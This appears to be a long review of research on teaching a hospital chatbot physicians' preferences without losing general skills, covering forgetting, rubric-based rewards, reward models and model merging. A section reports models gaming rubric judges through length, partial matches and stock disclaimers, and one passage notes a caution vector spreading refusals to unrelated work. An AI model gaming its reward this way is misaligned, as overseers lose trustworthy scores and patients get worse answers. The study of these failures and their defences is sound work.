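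Even for small models, average scores can hide large changes in individual skills. In the chemistry run that lost only 1.4 points on average, instruction following fell by 9 points while coding rose by almost 6.

Multiple-choice tests are especially poor at detecting damage. Joshi and colleagues found that at the highest learning rate, scores fell by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests and by 20 to 49 points on tests that required a written response. Four of the six general benchmarks in *RL's Razor* are multiple-choice. *Retaining by Doing* also tests ordinary conversation by having a judge compare a model's replies with GPT-4's. Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6 percent of these comparisons before training, none after SFT on arithmetic puzzles, and 42.0 percent after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

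A collapse like that may mean that the model has picked up a habit, such as answering everything in the style of a puzzle, and still has its earlier knowledge. A habit may be easier to reverse than lost knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for deeper changes by comparing models' internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. Similarity, where 1 means no change, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. This suggests that SFT changed more than the style of the answers, at least with the settings they used.

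More benchmarks might not help the hospital. Joshi and colleagues chose the same settings using three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, as they did using all nine of their tests. Three were enough because most abilities rose and fell together. No such test includes a referral letter, so the hospital would have to add its own letters and appointment code and have people check the results.

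### Choosing which preference pairs to use

The experiments described so far change how a model learns. Kim and colleagues kept DPO as the training method and changed the data instead. Their selection method, BAlign, scores each preference pair on the three risk features they had identified: the reference margin, the difference in length, and the overlap in vocabulary with general test material. It puts the three scores on a common scale, adds them with a weight on vocabulary, and keeps the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest totals. The table shows forgetting (F), followed by alignment gain (R), for models trained on all the pairs, a random 5 percent, or the selected 5 percent.

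| Model and type of pair | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |

When trained on the selected harmlessness pairs, Llama lost much less general performance and learned more of the preferences. But much of the reduction in forgetting came from training less. The full set has 42,537 harmlessness pairs, which gives about 1,000 updates over three passes, while 5 percent of them gives about 50. A random 5 percent produced 97 percent of the reduction in forgetting for Llama on harmlessness, and between 58 and 73 percent in the other three rows. The remaining 0.15-point difference in the first row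 is about how much the average would change if the model solved one more problem on the coding test. In that row, the benefit of careful selection was almost entirely that the model learned more of the preferences.

Llama initially ranked only 45 percent of the held-out harmlessness pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. The best alignment result in the table was 56 percent, which is still only modest agreement with the raters.

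BAlign's filter could be a poor fit for expert preferences. It treats a pair as risky if the model strongly agrees with the rater and, with less weight, if the model strongly disagrees. When the filter keeps only 5 percent of pairs, it probably keeps few strong disagreements. These may be the pairs that matter most to the hospital, such as corrections to an outdated dose. The test could not reveal this problem because HH-RLHF's training and held-out pairs both came from paid workers, so a model could score well without learning any correction that only a specialist would make.

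The hospital could adapt the method by filtering out pairs that the model already agrees with and pairs with very uneven lengths, while keeping strong disagreements that a second physician has checked. Nobody knows how much the model would forget if it were trained on those disagreements.

*APT* (Rao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took nearly the opposite approach and trained only on a model's weaknesses. The model first answers questions that have reference answers, and a scoring model picks out the poor attempts. The procedure then retrieves an equal number of similar questions from a larger pool, and the model answers those too. Training uses the model's own attempts as the rejected answers, and the cycle repeats. *APT* reports better results on the specialist tasks and no reduction in general ability for Llama 2 and Mistral 0.3, two older open models.

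This suggests that learning from mistakes need not be especially harmful if the dataset is small and the rejected answers are the model's own. It doesn't prove that Kim and colleagues are wrong about strong disagreements, because a model doesn't always strongly prefer its poor answer to the right one. The approach suits the hospital's needs better, since physicians would spend their time on the questions the chatbot gets wrong.

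### Replay, KL penalties and adapters

Replay means mixing old training data with the new, so that each update also has to preserve earlier abilities. InstructGPT's developers did this with pre-training text. A hospital that licenses a chatbot doesn't have the original training data, but it can use the original model. In a method called re-invocation, developers first train the model on the new task, then train it to match the original model's probabilities on a range of general prompts. This directly reduces the KL divergence from the original model on those prompts, which, according to the theory, should protect earlier abilities.

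Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 65.5 on the general benchmarks before any training:

| New task | General average after SFT | After SFT and re-invocation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| Tool use | 56.0 | 63.7 |
| Medicine | 60.2 | 62.6 |

Accuracy on the new tasks changed by no more than 0.2 points. Re-invocation recovered about four-fifths of the loss for tool use but less than half for medicine. Gentler SFT might have avoided much of the loss, so the hospital should try that before it pays for a second stage of training. It could also include requests for referral letters among the general prompts, which would protect the work its staff care about most.

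The evidence that KL penalties reduce forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* compared GRPO with a penalty weight of 0.05 to GRPO with no penalty, and found a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting in every case except Llama models trained on instruction following. When Joshi and colleagues used GRPO without a penalty to train Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, the model lost only 1.2 points. On-policy training may already keep the model close enough to its starting point. In DPO, the weight β has a clearer effect. Kim and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that higher values usually preserved more general performance but taught less of the preference.

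Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the change to the parameters themselves. It freezes the original model and adds a small trainable part to some of its matrices. If W is one of those matrices, the adapted model uses

W + B × A

where B and A are two thin matrices. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8 percent. The adapter still runs on every prompt, including requests for letters and code, so a small change of this kind can still do harm.

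*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman and colleagues (2024), is the best-known comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, and its title summarizes its finding. That finding leaves open whether LoRA offers a better trade-off between learning and forgetting or only trains the model more gently, which a lower learning rate might also do. Joshi and colleagues trained all of their models' parameters and list low-rank training among the cases that still need testing. A fair test would tune both methods for retention and compare their forgetting at the same level of learning. Whatever the result, LoRA has a practical advantage. It keeps the original parameters frozen, so the hospital could switch the adapter off when staff are writing letters or code, provided it doesn't merge the adapter into the model.

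## Controlled experiments with criteria written by experts

Most of the experiments on forgetting used questions with an answer key. A reply to a worried parent has no answer key, so the hospital would need another way to score the chatbot's replies, such as a rubric, before it could use GRPO. Since 2025 several groups have trained medical models on rubrics, some of which physicians wrote or corrected, but few tested their models outside medicine.

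### From a rubric to a reward

The procedure works like this:

1. A physician writes a list of criteria for a question, or corrects a list that a language model has drafted. Each criterion has a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the question.
3. Another language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
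4. GRPO uses the rewards to update the model.

*Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, helped to establish the method. In one of its medical examples, a 65-kilogram man has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose) for a full correction. But correcting the acidity too quickly is also dangerous, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq to begin with. The table shows how an answer would score if it did the calculation correctly but recommended all 780 mEq, based on the paper's weights for essential, important and optional criteria and for common pitfalls.

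| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose should be only a partial correction | 0.7 | No |
| Shows that the formula gives 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results accurately | 0.7 | Yes |
| Says that the results call for cautious treatment | 0.3 | No |
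| Warns about correcting the acidity too quickly | 0.9 | No |

The answer earns 1.7 points out of 5.3, a reward of 0.32. An answer that met every criterion except the optional one about caution would earn 5.0 out of 5.3, or 0.94.

The dangerous answer still gets about a third of the marks, because credit for good arithmetic partly offsets a fivefold overdose. This does little harm if other answers in the group recommend the right dose, since GRPO only compares answers within the group. But if every answer recommends 780, the one with the best arithmetic scores above average, and training makes it more likely. Preference pairs have the same problem when both answers are unsafe.

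### HealthBench and the source of the rubric

Much of the evidence on rubric training comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and roughly 48,000 criteria, written by physicians, for judging the replies. On HealthBench-Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, OpenAI reports scores of 0.0 percent for GPT-4o, 30.0 percent for its open model gpt-oss-120b and 31.6 percent for o3.

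Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to compare different sources of rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested the model on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| GRPO, judge gives a mark out of 10 | 23.9 |
| GRPO, judge marks against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| GRPO, machine-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0 |
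| GRPO, machine-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9 |
| GRPO, physicians' rubrics | 34.8 |

Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers. Those answers also contained expert knowledge, so this result doesn't make the physicians unnecessary. Machine-written rubrics scored 3 to 4 points lower without the reference answers. But replacing a mark out of 10 with a rubric that involved no expert added 8 points, so breaking the judgement into separate criteria seems to have mattered more than who wrote them.

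The table has no margins of error, and the 1.1-point gap between the last two rows could easily be chance. For their main results, Gunjal and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in both training and testing. A model that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes would therefore have kept its advantage in the test.

They did not measure whether the medical training worsened performance on other tasks. Their other benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, was used to test models trained on science questions chosen to match its topics.

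### ClinAlign's training results

Lyu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to imitate answers written by GPT-5.1. They split HealthBench into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 held-out ones. GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each training question, given the rubric and a clinician's ideal answer. Two passes of SFT on these 9,000 answers raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on the training questions from 41.3 percent to about 52 percent, with nearly all of the gain in the first pass. Its score on the held-out questions fluctuated without lasting improvement.

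They concluded that the model had memorised the rubrics. That may be right, but they tried only one set of training settings, and a different learning rate might have given a different result. They also used different questions for the rubric training that followed, so their two experiments don't isolate the effect of the method. *Rubrics as Rewards* makes a fairer comparison because it used the same pool of questions for SFT and GRPO. Its results also favour rubrics.

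The main experiment used the 7,034 medical questions whose rubrics physicians had checked. Qwen3-4B generated eight answers to each training question, Qwen3-32B scored them, and GRPO updated Qwen3-4B. The table shows results for the original model and for the models trained with GPT-5.1's draft rubrics and with the physicians' corrected versions.

| Test | Before | Draft rubrics | Corrected rubrics |
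|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| HealthBench, all questions | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Arena-Hard-v2 (general requests) | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 |
| Arena-Hard-v2 creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 |

Lyu and colleagues stopped training when performance levelled off, typically within 20 updates. If each update used 64 questions, 20 updates would cover only 1,280, so the model may never have trained on most of the rubrics the physicians checked. The extra questions may still be useful, because in a separate experiment with a fixed amount of computation, scores kept rising as the number of different questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, although the gains shrank. Those scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from each run's best checkpoint on HealthBench-Hard itself.

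### How much the physicians contributed

The physicians' time cost $15,173, at a rate of $24 an hour for 111 reviewers. A hospital in a high-wage country would probably pay several times that rate. On HealthBench-Hard, the drafts alone produced 90 percent of the gain, and the physicians' corrections added 1.7 points. The corrections mattered more on HealthBench as a whole, where the drafts produced about 60 percent of the gain. The drafts produced no gain on medical reasoning.

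On safety and ethics, the model trained on draft rubrics scored 3.6 points higher than the one trained on corrected rubrics. The difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.1 also had instructions to focus on safety when it wrote the drafts, so physicians may have removed some routine warnings that earned points on the safety test. Lyu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

However, the drafts already reflected expert judgement, because GPT-5.1 based them on the physicians' majority choices. The experiment therefore measures what the corrections added to the physicians' votes, and it has no condition without physician input.

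*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the experts' criteria with criteria the model writes itself. The model writes eight answers to a question, and a frozen copy of the original model combines them into one improved answer. The frozen copy then turns that answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4o grades the eight answers against these criteria, and GRPO uses the grades to update the model. The paper trained three small models on HealthBench conversations and tested them on 500 others, using physicians' criteria to score the answers. Training with self-written criteria worked about as well as training with physicians' criteria on two of the three models. It also beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the combined answers for all three. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO with self-written criteria scored 0.38 and SFT scored 0.28.

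This works when the model already has the knowledge but uses it inconsistently. If three of the eight replies to the fever message include a question about the child's age, the combined answer will probably include it too, and the rubric will then reward those three replies. If all eight replies give an outdated dose, the combined answer will almost certainly give the same dose. A physician's rubric would specify the new dose, but GRPO still couldn't teach the model that dose if none of the replies included it. Physicians' criteria are probably most valuable between these two cases, where the model sometimes produces the right answer but can't identify it as right.

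Lyu and colleagues also found a method that needs less of physicians' time. Working with physicians, they condensed the 7,034 rubrics into 119 general principles, sorted by matters such as urgency and whether the user is a professional. GPT-5.1 then used the relevant principles to write a rubric for each new question. On the same 7,034 questions, these rubrics gave a HealthBench-Hard score of 24.4, slightly higher than the score from the individually corrected rubrics. Adding 16,872 questions that no physician had reviewed raised the score to 27.2. The hospital's paediatricians could agree on a page of principles about fever, then check only a sample of the rubrics a model wrote from it.

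### Whether the general improvement is real

ClinAlign's most surprising result is that medical training more than doubled the model's score on Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from real users. A language model judges the answers. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the larger set of questions rose from 33.9 to 74.6, well above GPT-4.1 (50.0) and close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.0).

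The model seems unlikely to have learned that much about everything else from a short course of medical questions. Lyu and colleagues suggest that it learned to follow the user's intent, organise its advice and state its limits, which would help with many requests. It may also have learned to write the longer, more complete answers that model judges tend to favour. Jin and colleagues' training had likewise more than doubled Llama-3.1-8B's score on Arena-Hard, even without users' feedback.

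Qwen3-4B started at 15.0, so it had plenty of room to improve its presentation. The 30-billion-parameter model started higher and gained even more, which is evidence that the effect isn't limited to very weak models. But a hospital's chatbot has probably already had far more training in general helpfulness, so it might gain little.

The main results include no tests of coding, mathematics or general knowledge with checkable answers, so forgetting, F, can't be calculated. Even within medicine, reasoning improved much less than presentation, and Lyu and colleagues say their method did not substantially strengthen reasoning. Twenty small on-policy updates would probably cause little forgetting. ClinAlign provides some evidence that general helpfulness can improve alongside medical performance, but doesn't show that the model kept its other skills.

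HealthBench-Hard scores also call for caution. After training, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 33.4. An unofficial listing, LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard*, gives a raw score of 31.1 for OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The graders may have differed, but the comparison suggests that training on rubrics prepares a model unusually well for a test scored with rubrics.

### Simulated patients and search queries

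*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) started from a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and trained it on whole consultations. A second model played the patient in about 57,000 generated cases, and in some of them the patient hid symptoms or resisted advice. The model being trained could exchange up to 60 messages with the patient before submitting a diagnosis, a treatment plan and clinical notes. Liévin and colleagues adapted many of the criteria from published instruments for assessing consultations and medical records, and physicians did not write a rubric for each case.

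Their reward puts safety violations outside the average:

reward = 3 × (weighted average of six scores) − penalties

The treatment plan counts for three-ninths of the average, the diagnosis for two-ninths, and history-taking, communication, documentation and style for one-ninth each. The scheme deducts 2 points for inventing clinical information and 3 for an action that could seriously harm the patient. A consultation rated 0.8 on everything would score 2.4, but one such harmful action would reduce that to −0.6. Good arithmetic therefore could not make up for the dangerous dose in the answer that recommended 780 mEq of bicarbonate.

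Board-certified clinicians compared the trained and original models on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6 percent of cases and the original in 10.3 percent. Its largest advantage was in gathering information. On the safety of the treatment plan, 54.6 percent of comparisons were ties and the trained model won 42.3 percent. The models did not differ significantly in invented information. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence than a judge model's score because they were not part of the training signal. The trained model still had serious failures. In test cases designed to provoke mistakes, its rate of missed warning signs was 31.5 percent, down from 45.5 percent, according to the judge model.

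Liévin and colleagues describe five of their evaluation settings as out-of-domain, but all five are clinical, including cancer cases and patients who return for several visits. On AgentClinic, an outside test of diagnosis through conversation, accuracy rose from 81.4 to 85.6 percent on one set of cases and from 53.5 to 60.0 percent on another, but neither rise was statistically significant. On multiple-choice questions about written cases, accuracy fell from 94.2 to 93.7 percent, well within the margin of error. None of the tests covers code, general writing or refusals.

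*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment from Vanguard, an investment company. The team trained a model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, then checked the judge's scores against expert grades it had set aside. The hospital could do the same check with little effort before training on any rubric.

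The experiment also shows why partial marks help. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of passing a pass-or-fail test, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same result is

0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every reward is the same. In Vanguard's data, only 6.5 percent of groups had any variation in reward under a pass-or-fail test, compared with about 44 percent under a reward that combined a finer score for the search results with the experts' criteria. The finer search score alone gave 41.4 percent, but it did not make the rewrites better than the original questions. Adding the criteria raised the share of questions with the right document in the top three from 71.9 to 74.0 percent.

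A financial setting motivated the work, but Bansal and colleagues trained and tested on Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions. Two judges from outside the training process also scored the final answers slightly higher. The researchers did not test any ability beyond search and question answering, though this matters less for a small model that only rewrites queries than for a chatbot that also writes letters.

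### How models game a rubric

A model can raise its rubric score without writing better answers, either by exploiting the judge's mistakes or by exploiting gaps in the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the first problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + the judge's biases + random error

Training raises the total, and can do so by increasing the bias term, for instance through length or flattery.

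Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions with machine-written rubrics. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rechecked the judges' scores but was not used in training.

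With the weak judge, a growing share of the marks was undeserved. At the first check, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria the model had newly earned credit for. By the end it rejected 65 percent. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common error, about a third of the total, was giving full credit to an answer that met only one part of a criterion. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might award the 0.7 points for the calculation because the answer includes the figure of 780, even though it omits the lower dose. The dangerous answer's reward would then rise from 0.32 to 0.45.

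A better judge did not solve the second problem. The panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8 percent of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 2.91 lower on conciseness and 1.02 lower on overall quality.

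This probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded replies for including things. Criteria for including content held 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted material held 8.6 percent. A physician can easily list what a reply about fever should mention, but not every way it could mislead or bury the important point. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy many safety criteria by adding a standard disclaimer. The hospital's chatbot could earn those points by ending every reply with advice to see a doctor, without judging whether the child needed one.

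Physicians' rubrics may be less vulnerable to this problem, but they are not immune. HealthBench's criteria gave 76.1 percent of their weight to what an answer should include and 22.5 percent to what it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern on HealthBench. With the strong judge, the model's score was still rising at the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. A higher HealthBench score, including ClinAlign's, is therefore weak evidence that answers have improved overall.

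The panel was made up of models, and physicians might have rated the longer answers higher. The link between the rubrics' balance and the decline in quality is only a correlation, and the researchers ran each set-up once. ClinAlign reports a contrary result on Arena-Hard, where a judge preferred the trained model's answers to general requests. The length of training may explain the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes through their questions, while Lyu and colleagues usually stopped within 20 updates, before much gaming could develop.

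### Defences

Stopping training early is the simplest defence, provided the developer knows when to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its HealthBench-Hard answers every 20 steps. The stronger model's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72 percent, so a developer watching only that score would have seen steady progress.

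Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and calculate the average per token of

ln p(answer | question) − ln p(answer | question, rubric)

The value approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In the runs with a weak judge, the value peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest rubric score and then levelled off or fell. With the strong judge, the value kept improving to the end, even as answers became longer and less accurate, because it can't reflect what the rubric leaves out.

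Rubric dropout makes gaming harder during training. At each step, Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria, the same ones for every answer to a question so that scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion gets no reward on many of the steps, while an answer that is good in several ways still scores well. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average HealthBench-Hard score late in training, as graded by the stronger judge, from 28.2 to 30.1. The peak scores were almost the same, 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with it. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained very little from dropout, so it mainly protects against training for too long.

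Repeated criteria weaken this protection. If three criteria all reward a disclaimer and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a block, which improved the results further.

Other defences change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. Developers can also add penalties, though machine-written ones may not cover the mistakes a model actually makes. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2. Liévin and colleagues penalised long consultations because, without the penalty, their model worked through every possible symptom instead of asking questions that would test a diagnosis. The hospital's physicians could find such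 faults by reading a sample of replies during training without looking at the rubric, and then add a penalty for each fault.

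## Experiments that keep expert preferences in separate parts

The surest way to protect a general model is to leave its parameters unchanged and put the physicians' preferences in a separate part that the hospital can switch on, adjust the strength of, or remove. LENS does this, as does a low-rank adapter that the hospital keeps separate from the model. The hospital still needs to know what else the part changes when it is on, and how the system should decide when to use it.

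### A separate reward model

A reward model can hold expert preferences without changing the chatbot. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained such models in two stages. They first trained Meta's LLaMA-7B on about 91,000 general comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, then on comparisons from one of four domains: academic work, business, entertainment, or literature and art. These models picked the domain's preferred answer 83.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 77.9 percent for models that skipped the general stage.

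Domain training wore away some of the general preferences. To limit this, Cheng and colleagues added an imitation term to the second stage:

loss = ranking loss + 0.1 × next-token loss on the preferred answers

Average domain accuracy hardly changed, at 82.9 percent, and the models kept more of their general accuracy. In the business domain, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 preserved more general accuracy but clearly reduced domain accuracy.

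ChatGPT wrote the domain answers while playing a researcher, a manager, a talk-show host or a poet. No specialists took part, and the team assumed that the preferred answer in each domain was the one written by that domain's character. The reward models may have learned little more than to recognise tone, which is much easier than, for example, distinguishing a safe dose from a dangerous one.

The hospital could use a reward model without training the chatbot. The chatbot would write several replies to each message, and the reward model would pick one. If 10 percent of replies ask the child's age, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. The chatbot would have to write eight replies for each one it sends, and the reward model couldn't pick an answer that the chatbot never writes. Training the chatbot on the reward model's scores would remove the need for extra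 replies, but it would put the preferences into the chatbot's parameters.

### Adding the differences between models

Suppose the hospital has two models built from the same base, one trained on medical text and one trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Model merging combines them without further training. It subtracts the base model's parameters from each model's and adds both differences to the base:

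merged = base + (medical − base) + (aligned − base)

With only two parameters, the arithmetic might look like this:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Medical difference | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Alignment difference | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Base plus both differences | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Base plus half of each | 1.25 | 1.8 |

Medical training mainly changed parameter 1, and alignment mainly changed parameter 2. Adding both changes in full keeps most of each, but adding half of each, which averages the two models, weakens both.

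Now suppose the alignment difference for parameter 1 is −0.3 instead. The merged value is 1.1, which matches neither the medical model's 1.4 nor the aligned model's 0.7, and three-quarters of the medical change is lost. TIES, a popular merging method, handles such conflicts by dropping small changes and then keeping only those that agree with the dominant direction. Here it would keep the +0.4 and discard the −0.3, so the merged model would lose whatever the aligned model had gained from that change.

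*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduced this addition as a safety measure called MergeAlign. The paper combined versions of Llama-3-8B trained on medicine or finance with Meta's instruction-tuned version.

| Model | Medicine | Safe answers (medical model) | Finance | Safe answers (finance model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain model | 61.37 | 67.8 | 74.47 | 79.7 |
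| Instruction-tuned model | 58.07 | 99.3 | 70.84 | 99.3 |
| Merged model | 61.33 | 99.67 | 74.07 | 99.7 |

The merged models were about as safe as Meta's and kept nearly all of their average domain scores. Some individual finance scores changed much more than the finance average, though. Accuracy on questions about financial reports fell from 74.4 to 67.6 and recognition of named entities from 63.6 to 58.2, while the score on a sentiment test rose from 65.6 to 74.3.

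MergeAlign also beat direct preference training, which left the medical model safe on at most 89.6 percent of prompts. The comparison gave merging an advantage, because the team's preference training used only 7,000 examples while Meta's model had been through a far larger alignment effort. The domain models had gained knowledge from text and weren't trained on physicians' preferences, and the safety tests don't show how often the merged models refused harmless requests. Merging worked for a coding model too, but it made a mathematics model worse at mathematics and less safe.

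### When merging fails

Merging looked much less dependable in later experiments, especially with many models. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) used six methods to merge up to 12 publicly available versions of each of four base models, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Simple addition was the only method that reliably beat the base model, usually by less than 1 percent. TIES and the more elaborate methods brought little or no improvement.

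Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, measured how much of each specialist's ability remained after merging. They merged 25 groups of eight adapters for Mistral-7B. In about two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30 percent of its score, and only one group stayed within 10 percent of the original specialists. When they averaged eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 96.0 to 94.5 percent on a sentiment task, but from 78.9 to 19.7 percent on a two-choice test of pronoun understanding, far below guessing. The same tasks tended to fail whichever merging method the team used.

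Their results also complicate the two-parameter example. Across 28 pairs of models, the share of parameters with opposite signs had no significant relationship with the loss from merging. The difference between the two models' internal representations of the same text did predict the loss for four of the five methods. If those representations are a distance D apart, any merged model's representation must be at least D/2 from one of them. Opposite signs may matter little because many combinations of parameters can produce similar behaviour, although with only 28 pairs the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

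Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) continues to use disagreement between difference vectors as a proxy for interference. By that measure, two identical changes don't interfere, whatever their effects. If medical training and legal training damaged the hospital's code in the same way, the measure would not detect it. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found fewer opposite signs between models trained by reinforcement learning than between those trained by SFT. If Cao and colleagues are right, that is only weak evidence that the reinforcement-learning models would merge better.

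Merging sometimes preserves general abilities. *GIFT* (2026) reports that general knowledge and instruction following stayed about the same or improved slightly when its task adapters were merged into two instruction-tuned models. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), instruction following rose by about 1.5 points in merged Qwen agents, but in another comparison every merging method caused some loss. The hospital would have to test each merge separately.

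### Weighting a preference when the model is used

A difference vector can also work like a dial. Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, used DPO to train Mistral-7B to prefer expert answers to generic ones, and generic answers to polite refusals. They did this separately for medicine, finance and law, with questions and answers written by Claude 3 Sonnet. Subtracting the original parameters from the trained ones gave an "alignment vector" for each domain, which they applied as

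model = original + λ × vector

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the trained one. A negative value moves the model in the opposite direction.

For each medical question, the team checked which of the three answers the model gave the highest probability. It was the expert answer for 75 percent of questions at λ = 0 and 95 percent at λ = 0.5, and the refusal for 84 percent at λ = −1.2. All of these results came from a single training run.

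But the medical vector also affected other fields. At 0.5, it raised the share of expert answers from 81 to 100 percent in finance and from 78 to 100 percent in law. At −1.2, refusals came first for about three-quarters of questions in both. The vector seems to encode a general tendency to answer in detail or decline, with little that is specific to medicine. If a hospital used it to make the chatbot more cautious with patients, the chatbot could also decline other work.

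This spillover made it hard to set several domains independently. A search over combinations of λ found settings for 22 of the 27 ways to assign expert, generic or refusing behaviour to three domains, but the control was imprecise. When Shahriar and colleagues wanted refusals in medicine and finance but expert answers in law, they got the intended behaviour for 46, 42 and 78 percent of questions, respectively. Training a model jointly for that combination raised this to at least 98 percent in all three, but each new combination needed another training run.

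In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) put four preferences into one model, including one for psychological counselling. The table shows reward-model scores for Llama-3.2-3B. Each column has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
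| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same two plus counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors, the model scored higher than the original on every measure, so one model can combine several preferences. The vectors still interfered with each other, because the counselling vector lowered the other three scores, and the honesty score fell below its original level until Liang and colleagues added an honesty vector.

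They built each vector from two models, one trained on the preference pairs and one on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The cosine similarity between the two models' parameter changes ranged from −0.47 to −0.71, where −1 would mean the changes were in exactly opposite directions. Making a preference's vector negative therefore differs from training the model on the reverse preference, which may be one reason negative settings of λ are hard to control.

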